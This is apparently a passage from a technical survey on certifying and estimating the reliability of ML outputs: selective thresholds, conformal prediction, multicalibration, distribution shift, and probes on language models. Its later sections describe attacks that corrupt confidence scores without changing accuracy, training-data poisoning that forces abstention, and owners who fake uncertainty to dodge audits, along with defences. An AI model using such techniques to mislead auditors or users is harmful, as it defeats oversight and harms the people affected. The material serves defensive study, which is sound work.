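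Roth's proposals also answer part of the objection about responsibility. Jurors can rarely assess a DNA program, and telling them to treat its result with caution doesn't change that. Disclosure lets a defendant's expert run the program on samples with known answers, including some as small or degraded as the one in the case. The jury then learns how often the program is wrong under comparable conditions, which is more useful than its average error rate or a general warning that machines make mistakes.

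## How finely reliability can be conditioned on context

The more narrowly a designer defines the conditions for an error rate, the fewer cases are available to measure it. A designer can guarantee an average error rate with few assumptions and a moderate amount of data. Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee reliability at every input. Guarantees for groups of cases lie between these extremes.

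### Certifying a threshold

A threshold that gave a 1% error rate on test images may give a higher one in use, because the sample was finite and the designer chose the threshold to suit it. Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a procedure that allows for both effects. The designer sets a target risk r* and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, and collects m labelled cases that played no part in training. The procedure has four steps:

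1. Sort the cases by confidence score.
2. Take a threshold in the middle of the range still under search, and count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate from these two counts, using the same binomial equation as an uncertainty wrapper.
4. Move to a lower threshold if the limit is below r* and to a higher one if it is not, then repeat from step 2.

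The search tries k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ thresholds, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each upper limit gets a failure probability of δ/k, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. The cases must be independent and come from the same distribution as the cases encountered in use, but the model and the score can be anything. A poor score lowers the coverage without invalidating the guarantee.

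For the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 calibration images and δ = 0.001. Error rates on separate test images met all six targets, from 1% to 6%, but the published upper limits look too low. At the 1% target, the network made about 31 errors on about 3,900 accepted calibration images. For those counts, the binomial equation gives an upper limit of about 1.3% at δ = 0.001, or about 1.5% after dividing δ by the 13 thresholds. The paper lists 0.99%, but the counts don't support a 1% limit at 99.9% confidence.

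Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the same idea to language models. Their method accepts as many answers as it can while keeping the upper limit at or below the target, and reports failure if no threshold qualifies. They tested seven open models, using semantic entropy as the score and 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-7B got 21.2% of all questions wrong. With a 5% target, it answered 57% of the questions and got 4.3% of those wrong. Vicuna-7B got 41% of all questions wrong, and no threshold met the 5% target in any split.

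The proof in the paper doesn't cover the algorithm as Dong and Shinnou describe it. The proof assumes K candidate thresholds fixed in advance, each with a failure probability of δ/K, but the algorithm tries every score that occurs in the calibration data, each with the full δ. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which allows the full δ at each step if the order is fixed beforehand and testing stops at the first failure. Their algorithm instead continues after failures and returns the last threshold that passes. If it stopped at the first failure, it would stop at the first step for any useful target, because it starts with a single accepted answer, which is never enough to certify such a target.

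The error rates were below the target in most settings. For Vicuna-13B and a 5% target, however, only 14 of the 100 splits produced a threshold, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%. Even a valid procedure can have such results, because a split without a threshold counts as a success under the guarantee.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, returns a set of possible answers in place of a single answer or an abstention. A large set indicates high uncertainty. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with its simplest version, split conformal prediction:

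1. Fit a model on half of the labelled cases.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the answer y fits the input x badly. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability of class y.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the m remaining cases, and sort these scores.
4. Take the ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest score as the cutoff q, where α is the permitted failure rate.
5. For a new input x, return every answer y for which s(x, y) ≤ q.

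If m is 99 and α is 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The set for a new image then contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives a pedestrian 0.6, a cyclist 0.3 and a post 0.1, the set is "pedestrian or cyclist".

The set is guaranteed to contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. This holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, the score of its true answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument requires only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It works for any model, although a bad model produces large sets. The conformal literature calls this probability "coverage", but the term "containment" avoids confusion with the share of accepted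 cases, which is also called coverage.

A system could abstain whenever the set has more than one answer, but the guarantee may not hold for the answers it accepts. Suppose half of all sets contain two answers and always include the true one, and the other half contain a single answer that is right 80% of the time. Overall, the sets include the true answer 90% of the time, which meets a 90% guarantee, but the selective risk is 20%.

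The containment rate is also an average over inputs. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) give the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. The ranges are right 95% of the time, but if 5% of the patients are under 25, they could be wrong for all of those patients and right for everyone else.

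### Why no method can guarantee reliability at every input

The doctor's patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for each of them:

P(true answer in the set | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every input x and every distribution of the data.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that only useless methods achieve this. In Barber and colleagues' version for numerical answers, the prediction intervals must have infinite average length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly. Lee and Ren (2025) explain informally in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* that if inputs vary continuously, the new input differs from every earlier one, so the data contain no information about how much the answers vary at exactly that input.

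Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, turn this intuition into a short proof. With K possible classes, it goes as follows:

1. Choose any input x₀ that has zero probability of recurring exactly.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one except at x₀, where every class is equally likely to be the true answer.
3. A sample of any finite size contains x₀ with probability zero, so the data look the same in both worlds. The method must therefore return the same sets at x₀ in both.
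4. In the second world, the probability that a set contains the true answer at x₀ is the set's average size divided by K. The guarantee requires this to be at least 1 − α, so the average size is at least (1 − α)K.
5. The sets are the same in the real world, so they are just as large there.

With three classes and α = 0.1, the sets at x₀ must contain at least 2.7 classes on average, even if the classifier is always right there. A method that ignores the data and returns all three classes 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise achieves this minimum. For numerical answers, the true answer in the second world can be uniformly distributed over an interval of any length, so the average length of the sets must be infinite.

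Tibshirani and colleagues derive the result from the theory of hypothesis tests. A prediction set contains the answers that a test does not reject. The guarantee limits how often the test may reject a true answer, but the set is small only if the test rejects many false ones. No test can distinguish the two worlds, so at x₀ a test can reject a random answer no more often than it may reject the true one.

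The same argument applies to estimates of reliability. Suppose a method puts an upper limit on the error probability of each of a detector's outputs, and the limit must hold with 95% confidence at every input, whatever the distribution. If the detector always fails at x₀ in the second world, the only correct limit there is 100%, so the method must return 100% for x₀ at least 95% of the time in both worlds.

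Assumptions about the data make guarantees at individual inputs possible. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook prediction interval for linear regression is valid at every input if the relationship is linear and the errors are normally distributed with constant variance. If answers change smoothly with the input, methods that average over neighbouring cases approach this guarantee as the amount of data grows. A claim about how reliable an output is on one image therefore depends on an assumption about which other images resemble it.

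Protecting every group above a certain size is possible, but it makes the intervals much wider. One simple way to get 95% containment in every group that includes at least a tenth of the patients is to require 99.5% containment overall. A group that makes up 10% of the cases and fails more than 5% of the time would by itself push the overall failure rate above 0.5%. With normally distributed errors, this makes the intervals about 43% wider, and protecting every group that makes up at least 1% of the cases makes them about 78% wider. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better when no input recurs exactly. Some possible groups consist of exactly the hard cases, and one can't tell from the data which groups these are.

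### Guarantees for chosen groups

The impossibility results apply to guarantees that must hold for all inputs or all large groups. A designer who specifies the groups in advance can do much better and choose among several kinds of guarantee.

If the groups don't overlap, the designer can run conformal prediction separately in each. Each group needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, or 19 for 95% containment, because with fewer the procedure returns every possible answer. Even with 19 cases, the true containment is below 95% in about 38% of calibration samples, because the guarantee is an average over calibration samples as well as over new cases. A certified threshold is more demanding because its limit has to hold for the particular calibration sample with probability 1 − δ.

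Groups often overlap, since an image can be both foggy and dark. Barber and colleagues compute a cutoff for each sufficiently large group that contains the new case and use the highest one. This protects every listed group, but it can produce large sets if one group is hard. Lee and Ren describe a method by Gibbs and colleagues that can instead fit a single cutoff as a sum of terms, one for each group that contains the case. This method also achieves the required containment within every group on a finite list.

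The list of groups can be infinite if it isn't too flexible. Barber and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If each group consists of all inputs within some distance of a centre, the VC dimension is d + 1, where d is how many numbers describe each input. With n cases, useful intervals are possible if the VC dimension is small compared with δn/log²(n), where δ is now the smallest group share to protect. If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, a guarantee that assumes only exchangeability is no better than the simple approach of widening every interval. A small CIFAR photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so the VC dimension for neighbourhoods of pixel values is 3,073, which is above this limit when there are 1,500 cases. For inputs described by five weather measurements, the VC dimension is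 6.

Lee and Ren put these targets into one formula. Let miss(x) be the probability that the set for input x fails to contain the true answer, and let f(x) be a weight that is never negative. The requirement is

E[f(X) · miss(X)] / E[f(X)] ≤ α for every f in a chosen collection F.

If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the left side is the failure rate in that group. If f decreases gradually with distance from a point, the left side is a weighted average of the failure rate over the point's neighbourhood. If the collection contains every possible f, the guarantee is again the impossible one. Lee and Ren's own method limits a power mean of the failure rates over the collection, usually the root mean square, rather than each rate separately. If the root mean square is at most 10%, a failure rate of 30% or more can occur in at most one ninth of the neighbourhoods on average. Limiting the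 ordinary average to 10% would allow it in up to a third of them.

Sometimes the group of interest is new, such as a hospital or a blood donor that contributed no calibration data. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) treats each environment as a unit. One of its methods finds the cutoff that each calibration environment would need, then applies the conformal rule to these cutoffs. With probability 1 − δ, the resulting sets contain the true answer for at least a share 1 − α of the cases in the new environment. This requires at least 1/δ − 1 calibration environments, however many cases each one supplies. In the blood-cell study, 33 donors would be enough for δ = 5%, but the method would have to use the most difficult donor's cutoff. Duchi and colleagues also show that an exact guarantee for each environment is impossible. Their guarantee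 for a new environment assumes that it comes from the same source as the others.

### Multicalibration

A designer who needs probabilities instead of sets can ask for calibration within each group. A confidence score s is multicalibrated on a list of groups, up to a tolerance ε, if

|P(output correct | s = t, case in G) − t| ≤ ε

for every group G on the list and every score t, leaving out combinations too rare to measure. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, compares only the average score in each group with the share of correct outputs there. The constant score of 0.905 from the earlier example is perfectly calibrated overall but not multicalibrated for fog, where it should be 0.50.

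*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) shows that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than the description of the groups. One way to build such a predictor is to correct the score repeatedly. The designer finds a group and a score level at which the score is too high or too low by some amount r on average, shifts the score by r for those cases, and searches again. Each shift reduces the mean squared error by w · r², where w is the share of all cases that were shifted. That error can't fall below zero, so the process ends. With a finite sample, the designer needs fresh data to check that the corrections don't just fit noise.

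Multicalibration covers only the groups on the list. Consider an invented detector with these accuracies, where the four situations are equally common:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 50% |
| Fog | 50% | 90% |

A constant score of 0.7 is multicalibrated for clear weather, fog, day and night, because the detector is right on 70% of the cases in each. But the score is off by 20 points for every combination of weather and time of day in the table. Adding the four combinations to the list of groups would fix this, but each added combination needs its own data.

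### What each situation costs in data

Suppose a designer wants to certify, with 95% confidence, that the error rate in one situation is below 1%. If the component makes no errors in n independent trials, the binomial equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05, where b is the upper limit on the error rate. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, the designer needs 299 trials without an error, or 473 if there is one error. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that Dong and Shinnou also tried, would require almost 15,000 error-free trials. On TriviaQA's open-ended questions, with a 5% target, it produced no threshold in any split for six of the seven models.

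Ten yes-or-no factors, such as rain, darkness and a dirty lens, combine into 1,024 situations, which require about 306,000 error-free trials in total. Each certificate at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so up to 51 of the 1,024 could be wrong on average. The last column of the table shows how many trials are needed to be 95% confident that all the certificates are right.

| Yes-or-no factors | Situations | Trials, 95% confidence in each | Trials, 95% confidence in all |
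|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 5 | 32 | 9,568 | 20,576 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 306,176 | 1,011,712 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 9.8 million | 43.7 million |

These figures are optimistic because they assume no errors occur. A component with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the designer allows, would get through 299 trials without an error only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would do so only 74% of the time.

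The totals also assume that the designer can collect equal numbers of cases from every situation. In the driving images used to test CUBICS, 22 of 24,650 people were in fog at dawn or dusk. At that rate, a random sample would need about 335,000 people to include 299 in those conditions. A test track or simulator can supply rare conditions faster, but its results apply to the road only if the component fails equally often in both places.

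Designers reduce the amount of data needed by letting situations share it. An uncertainty wrapper does this by merging combinations that seem to have similar error rates. A regression could estimate one effect for each of the ten factors, which takes 11 numbers instead of 1,024. The regression would fail for the detector in the previous table, because neither fog nor darkness has any effect on average, but their combination has a large effect.

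### When abstention widens gaps between groups

Using a single threshold for all cases can also affect groups very differently. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) studied five datasets on which earlier work had found models relying on misleading shortcuts. In one, a model has to recognize pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

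Jones and colleagues formed a group for each combination of the true answer and the misleading feature. They trained standard networks without group information, applied one threshold to the softmax score, and measured accuracy in each group as the threshold rose. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group followed three patterns:

- On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage fell from 100% to 50%. The second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 to 20 points.
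- On the chest X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognize hair colour, it fell. Within the worst group, the more confident the model was, the more likely it was to be wrong.

The worst group started with more errors, so some difference was to be expected. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers but draws them at random, regardless of group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst group. Jones and colleagues found similar results when they used Monte Carlo dropout as the score.

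The explanation involves the margin, which is the confidence of a correct answer and minus the confidence of an incorrect one. A threshold τ withholds all answers with margins between −τ and τ. Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and τ is 1:

| Mean margin in the group | Accuracy without abstention | Share accepted | Accuracy among accepted |
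|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 38% | 82% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The threshold lowers the last group's accuracy because most of its confident answers are errors. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric margin distributions with a further regularity condition, accuracy without abstention determines whether raising the threshold steadily helps or harms a group, and in this example the dividing line is 50%. The gap between the other two groups shrinks from 24 to 17 points when measured as a difference in accuracy, but grows from about 5 to 20 when measured as a ratio of error rates.

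As a remedy, Jones and colleagues tested training for similar accuracy across groups before adding a threshold. They used group DRO, which requires group labels in training but not in use. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group. The study shows that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups, but not how often this happens in other applications, because the datasets were chosen for their known shortcuts.

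Estimating reliability by situation might not expose the problem, because the groups depend on the true answer. As with the detector in fog, most "healthy" outputs for patients without a tube can be right because few of these patients have fluid, even if the model misses most of those who do. Conformal prediction can address this by calibrating a separate cutoff for each possible answer. "Fluid" then stays in the prediction set for, say, 95% of the patients who have it, although many healthy patients may get an uncertain result.

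### The reference class problem

Group-conditional methods require someone to choose the groups in advance. This choice raises the reference class problem in probability, which John Venn discussed in the nineteenth century. Every case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an event can differ between them. The generality problem about reliable processes, mentioned earlier, has the same structure.

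Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This sensible advice doesn't always pick out one class. Suppose a detector's error rate is 4% in fog, 2% in fog on motorways and 12% in fog at night, each measured on many images. A new image shows a foggy motorway at night, and there are no earlier images of that combination. The image belongs to both narrower classes, and neither contains the other. If an abstention is 5% as bad as an error, Chow's rule is to accept the output using the 2% rate for foggy motorways, but to abstain using the 12% rate for foggy nights.

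The data are compatible with any error rate for the combination, so a single estimate requires an assumption. If being on a motorway and driving at night each change the odds of an error in fog by a constant factor, the estimate is 6.3%, and the system should abstain. The assumption may be wrong, since oncoming headlights, for instance, could make motorways much harder at night than these factors imply.

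Instead of estimating a rate, the designer could use the worst error rate among the classes that contain the case, much as Barber and colleagues use the highest cutoff. This policy is cautious, but it also depends on which classes are listed. With enough small classes, such as the make of the car ahead or the last digit of its number plate, one of them will have a high error rate by chance, and the system will abstain for no good reason.

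Knowledge of how the component works can shorten the list. The last digit of a number plate, unlike fog, has no plausible effect on whether the detector finds a pedestrian. Such knowledge comes from physics, engineering and earlier failures, and it can miss things, as the chest tubes show. Two engineers with the same records can therefore assign different reliabilities to the same output without either making an arithmetic mistake. Collecting images of foggy motorways at night would settle their disagreement about this output, but they could disagree again about an image that was also taken through a scratched lens.

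## Whether reliability estimates survive changed conditions and attack

Every reliability estimate is fitted to past cases, whether a designer is setting a threshold, training a probe or counting errors in fog, and it is trustworthy only while new cases resemble the past ones. The guarantees for certified thresholds and conformal sets also depend on this resemblance. Unfamiliar conditions can therefore make a component wrong more often and also make its estimated error rate too low.

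A distribution shift can take several forms. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule connecting inputs to answers stays the same, as when a detector trained in clear weather is used in fog. In a new-class shift, the right answer is not among those the component can give, as when a classifier for German traffic signs is shown a sign used only in another country.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

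Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a language model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on mixtures in which half the questions came from another collection, such as one about news articles. The model was right on 81% of the familiar questions and on 18% to 48% of the unfamiliar ones, depending on the collection. It was less confident on unfamiliar questions, but still too confident. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones.

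A score that is too low for one kind of question and too high for another ranks cases wrongly when the two are mixed. This miscalibration therefore harms abstention even at a fixed coverage, where only the ranking matters.

Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a random forest to predict whether an answer was correct, using the model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Some of the forest's training questions came from a third collection, which was unfamiliar to the model and was not used in the test. The table gives the share of questions each system could answer at 80% accuracy, averaged over 20 pairs of collections.

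| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% |
| Same, with the third collection added to the model's training | 51.8% |
| Random forest, fitted on familiar questions only | 53.7% |
| Random forest, fitted on familiar questions and the third collection | 56.1% |
| Ideal ordering | 74.9% |

Fitting the forest on one kind of unfamiliar question helped with another kind, especially when the two collections used similar passages. The advantage almost disappeared when the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar. When the designer had examples from the test collection, training the answering model on them worked better than fitting the forest on them.

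### Image classifiers

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argued that researchers had tested confidence scores too narrowly. Studies of error detection mostly used test images from the same source as the training images. Studies of outlier detection measured whether a score could spot unusual images, including ones the classifier got right. Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, that instead measures AURC on six image collections under several kinds of shift, including image corruption, new hospitals, unseen subtypes of known classes and new classes.

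The maximum softmax probability, with or without Monte Carlo dropout, was best or close to best on nearly every test except those with new classes. More elaborate scores did well on some tests and badly on others. For example, the reserve that Deep Gamblers learns had an AURC of 0.004 on cancer-detection images from familiar hospitals, compared with 0.010 for an ordinary network's softmax probability. On images from new hospitals, the reserve's AURC was 0.218, compared with 0.143 for the softmax probability. ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate confidence, beat the softmax probability on images from both sets of hospitals, but had more than twice its AURC on wildlife photographs.

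Outlier scores were useful mainly for new classes. One such score measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, this score had an AURC (lower is better) of 0.222 when the test included new classes from another dataset, compared with 0.255 for the softmax probability. On unseen subtypes of known classes, it did worse than the softmax probability, with an AURC of 0.158 compared with 0.070.

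Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical fault that can make the softmax probability look worse than it is. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high scores to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC from 86% to 95%.

Even when the softmax probability is the best available score, it can be unreliable under severe shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures how much the accuracy of vision models for satellite and other geospatial images improves when a system declines the least confident 10% of cases. The improvement shrank to zero as the shift became more severe, and it became negative for the most overconfident models, which means they were more accurate on the cases they declined than on those they accepted. For example, if a model is right on 60% of all images and on 70% of the 10% it declines,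 its accuracy on the rest is 58.9%.

Rabanser and Papernot found that the selective classification gap grew with the severity of the shift and that the classifiers began to assign high confidence to their errors. They found this both in a small artificial problem and in cancer detection at a new hospital.

Confidence can also remain largely unchanged when an input merely contains less information. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed two thirds of the frames from videos before Google's Gemini answered questions about them. Its confidence scores changed only modestly. A stricter threshold still reduced the error rate among accepted answers, so a designer who checked only that would have missed the problem.

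### Probes on language models

Probes depend heavily on the questions used to train them. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. They measured ranking by the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 for an ideal ordering, 0 for a random ordering and negative for anything worse than random. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the shift generally increasing from left to right. The answer probability needs no training, so its value is the same in every column.

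| Score | Same dataset | Range of other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short answers** | | | | | |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Probe combined with answer probability | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
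| **Long answers** | | | | | |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Answer probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Tests on the original dataset alone would show little difference between the two layers and would favor a middle-layer probe over the answer probability. For short answers, the answer probability is the better choice on any other data. The combined score relies more on the answer probability the farther a case is from the probe's training data. In the experiment, this score ranked the whole test set at once, so a system that scores one answer at a time would need a modified version.

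The activations still contain information about errors after a shift, since probes trained on the new data can find it, but the relationship between activations and correctness changes. For long answers, the results also depend on the grading method. When a language model graded the answers instead of an automatic consistency score, the same probe reached 0.08 to 0.14 on shifted data, which is better but still weak. The tests used models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

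Other studies also find that reliability estimates can get worse on unfamiliar data. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes transfer reasonably well between datasets in one domain, such as two sets of mathematics problems, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), probes and separate assessor models improved calibration on familiar tasks, but part of the gain disappeared on unfamiliar code and factual questions. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that raw activations were hard to beat on familiar data, but compressed and structured features held up better when the data shifted.

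*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tests models that grade other models' answers. Probes beat the alternatives on one unseen benchmark for every model family, but on another they did worse than confidence stated in words for several models. The paper attributes this to the second benchmark being easier, so the usual overconfidence of stated probabilities did less harm.

No score is best in all of these comparisons. The softmax probability and the answer probability are hard to beat when the shift is unknown, but both can become useless, as happened with geospatial images and long answers.

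### Reweighting old cases

If a designer knows how conditions have changed, it may be possible to repair a conformal guarantee without new labels. Ordinary split conformal prediction counts every calibration case equally. A weighted version gives a case with input x the weight

w(x) = (frequency of x in use) / (frequency of x in calibration).

For a new input x, the cutoff is the smallest calibration score q for which

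Σ w(x_i) over cases with score at most q ≥ (1 − α) · [Σ w(x_i) over all calibration cases + w(x)].

If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule. If no calibration score satisfies the inequality, the method returns every possible answer.

Suppose 10 of 100 calibration images are foggy, but half the images in deployment will be. Each foggy image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each clear one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The 100 images are then worth about 36 equally weighted ones, by the standard formula (Σw)²/Σw². If only one calibration image had been foggy, its weight would be 50, and a new foggy image would account for a third of the total weight, including its own. Because a third exceeds α = 0.1, the method would have to return every possible answer for that image.

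Reweighting calibration data to match the conditions of use assumes that the relationship between inputs and answers stays the same and that every kind of input encountered in use could have occurred in calibration. If calibration included no fog, for example, no finite weight on the calibration examples can make up for its absence. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) notes that guarantees under covariate shift often rest on this second assumption.

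The guarantee also depends on correct weights. Designers usually estimate them by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from inputs in use, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers for either set. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and assigns an input a probability e of coming from use, that input's weight is e/(1 − e). Errors in e carry over to the guarantee, and they are likely to be largest for inputs that are rare in the calibration data, which have the largest weights.

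### Bounding errors on arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues dropped the assumption that new inputs resemble old ones. A classifier that has to answer everything then can't have a useful guarantee, because an adversary who finds one error can fill the test set with copies of it. A confidence threshold doesn't help if the model is confident in that error. Their learner can abstain, and it receives all the test inputs, without labels, before it decides where to do so. For yes-or-no questions, the procedure is:

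1. Train a classifier h on n labelled examples.
2. Search for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

This works because the true rule, if it is a classifier of the same type as h, agrees with h on all the training examples. So if h is wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs and the learner still accepts them, step 2 could find the true rule, and the procedure can't stop yet. The learner also never abstains on a training example, so it will rarely abstain on new inputs from the same source.

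With n labelled examples and n test inputs, the learner can achieve

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ),

where d is the VC dimension of the type of classifier. The share of test inputs that the learner accepts and gets wrong is at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, it also abstains on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. This holds even against an adversary who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm.

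The guarantee requires a lot of data. For a linear classifier with nine inputs (d = 10), reaching ε = 1% takes about 4.6 million labelled examples and as many test inputs. Halving ε takes roughly four times as much data, compared with roughly twice as much when conditions don't change. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this slower rate in general.

The other drawback is that the learner may abstain on slightly more than half of all test inputs if an adversary replaces half of them. The error bound also limits errors as a share of all test inputs, so it is weaker than a bound on selective risk. A learner that abstains on 90% of inputs could satisfy the bound with ε = 1% and still get a tenth of its answers wrong.

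The true rule must not change between training and use. For example, the guarantee would fail for a detector of illegal images if the law changed. The chosen type of classifier must also be able to represent the true rule exactly. If even the best classifier of that type has an error rate of 2%, no learner can guarantee that errors on test inputs and abstentions on ordinary ones will both stay below 5%. Because the method needs a batch of test inputs, it suits a website that reviews the day's uploads every night, but not a car that has to react to each image as it arrives.

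In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues filled half the test set with almost identical copies of eight misclassified images. SelectiveNet, which decides when to abstain without seeing the test set, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% in the test with copies. The second figure is too high to be an average over the whole test set, half of which was ordinary letters, so it presumably describes the copies alone. A simplified version of Goldwasser and colleagues' method, which trained a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, had low error and rarely abstained on ordinary letters.

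### Attacks that leave accuracy unchanged

Adversarial attacks usually alter an input slightly to make a model give a wrong answer, but they can also damage only its confidence scores. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made tiny changes to images that left every answer the same but made the model less confident when it was right and more confident when it was wrong.

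The attack worked on ImageNet-trained networks whose confidence estimates came from softmax scores, ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout or SelectiveNet. At the strongest setting tested, about 20% of EfficientNet-B0's most confident predictions were wrong, although its overall accuracy hadn't changed. A user who accepted only those predictions would have gained almost nothing from abstention. The changes to an image can be smaller than in an ordinary attack because they don't have to change the predicted class. The attacker also doesn't need access to the network's internals.

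Such an attack raises the error rate among accepted outputs, so checking a random sample of them would reveal it, but monitoring overall accuracy would not. The attack is limited in practice because the attacker has to know the correct answer for each image to decide whether to raise or lower the confidence.

An attacker may also want a system to abstain more often. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Lorenz and colleagues in which corrupted training data made a classifier abstain on many inputs, which can overload the people who then have to handle them.

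### Owners who create false uncertainty

Rabanser and colleagues studied a different threat, in which the owner misuses the model's ability to abstain. Suppose a lender wants to avoid a group of applicants without openly rejecting them. It could alter its model so that predictions for these applicants always appear uncertain, then send their cases through a long review that many will abandon. Regulators would see few rejections, and an audit of the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong because its predictions would still be correct.

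Rabanser and colleagues proved that a network's owner can always change its confidence on a chosen region of inputs without changing its outputs elsewhere. They also trained such models on images and on tables of personal data, and reported that confidence fell in the chosen regions while accuracy remained high.

The proposed defence relies on false uncertainty being a form of miscalibration. If a model is right on 95% of a group's cases but its confidence is only 55%, an auditor with labelled cases from that group can measure the difference. But the owner may want to keep the model secret, and could then give the auditor invented scores. The defence therefore includes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The owner proves that the scores on the auditor's cases come from the hidden model and that their calibration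 error is below a public limit. Proving only that the scores come from the model wouldn't be enough, because a manipulated model can itself produce misleading scores.

The auditor's cases must include the affected group, but an average over all cases can still hide the problem. If the group makes up 1% of the cases and its confidence is 40 points too low, it adds only 0.4 points to the expected calibration error. Checking each group separately, as multicalibration does, would reveal the error, but the auditor has to know which groups to check.

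A model can fail an audit without any bad intent, since models trained in good faith can also be underconfident. Passing doesn't prove that the model is fair, either. If a lender collected hardly any data on a group, its model could be inaccurate but well calibrated for that group, and the lender would still send most people in the group to the long review.

### What each estimator depends on

The four approaches rely on different information, so different changes mislead them.

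| Approach | Information it relies on | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on confidence | The model's outputs | Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, altered inputs, a manipulative owner |
| Trained abstention or a probe | Patterns learned from training cases | New tasks and domains, and for SelectiveNet also altered inputs |
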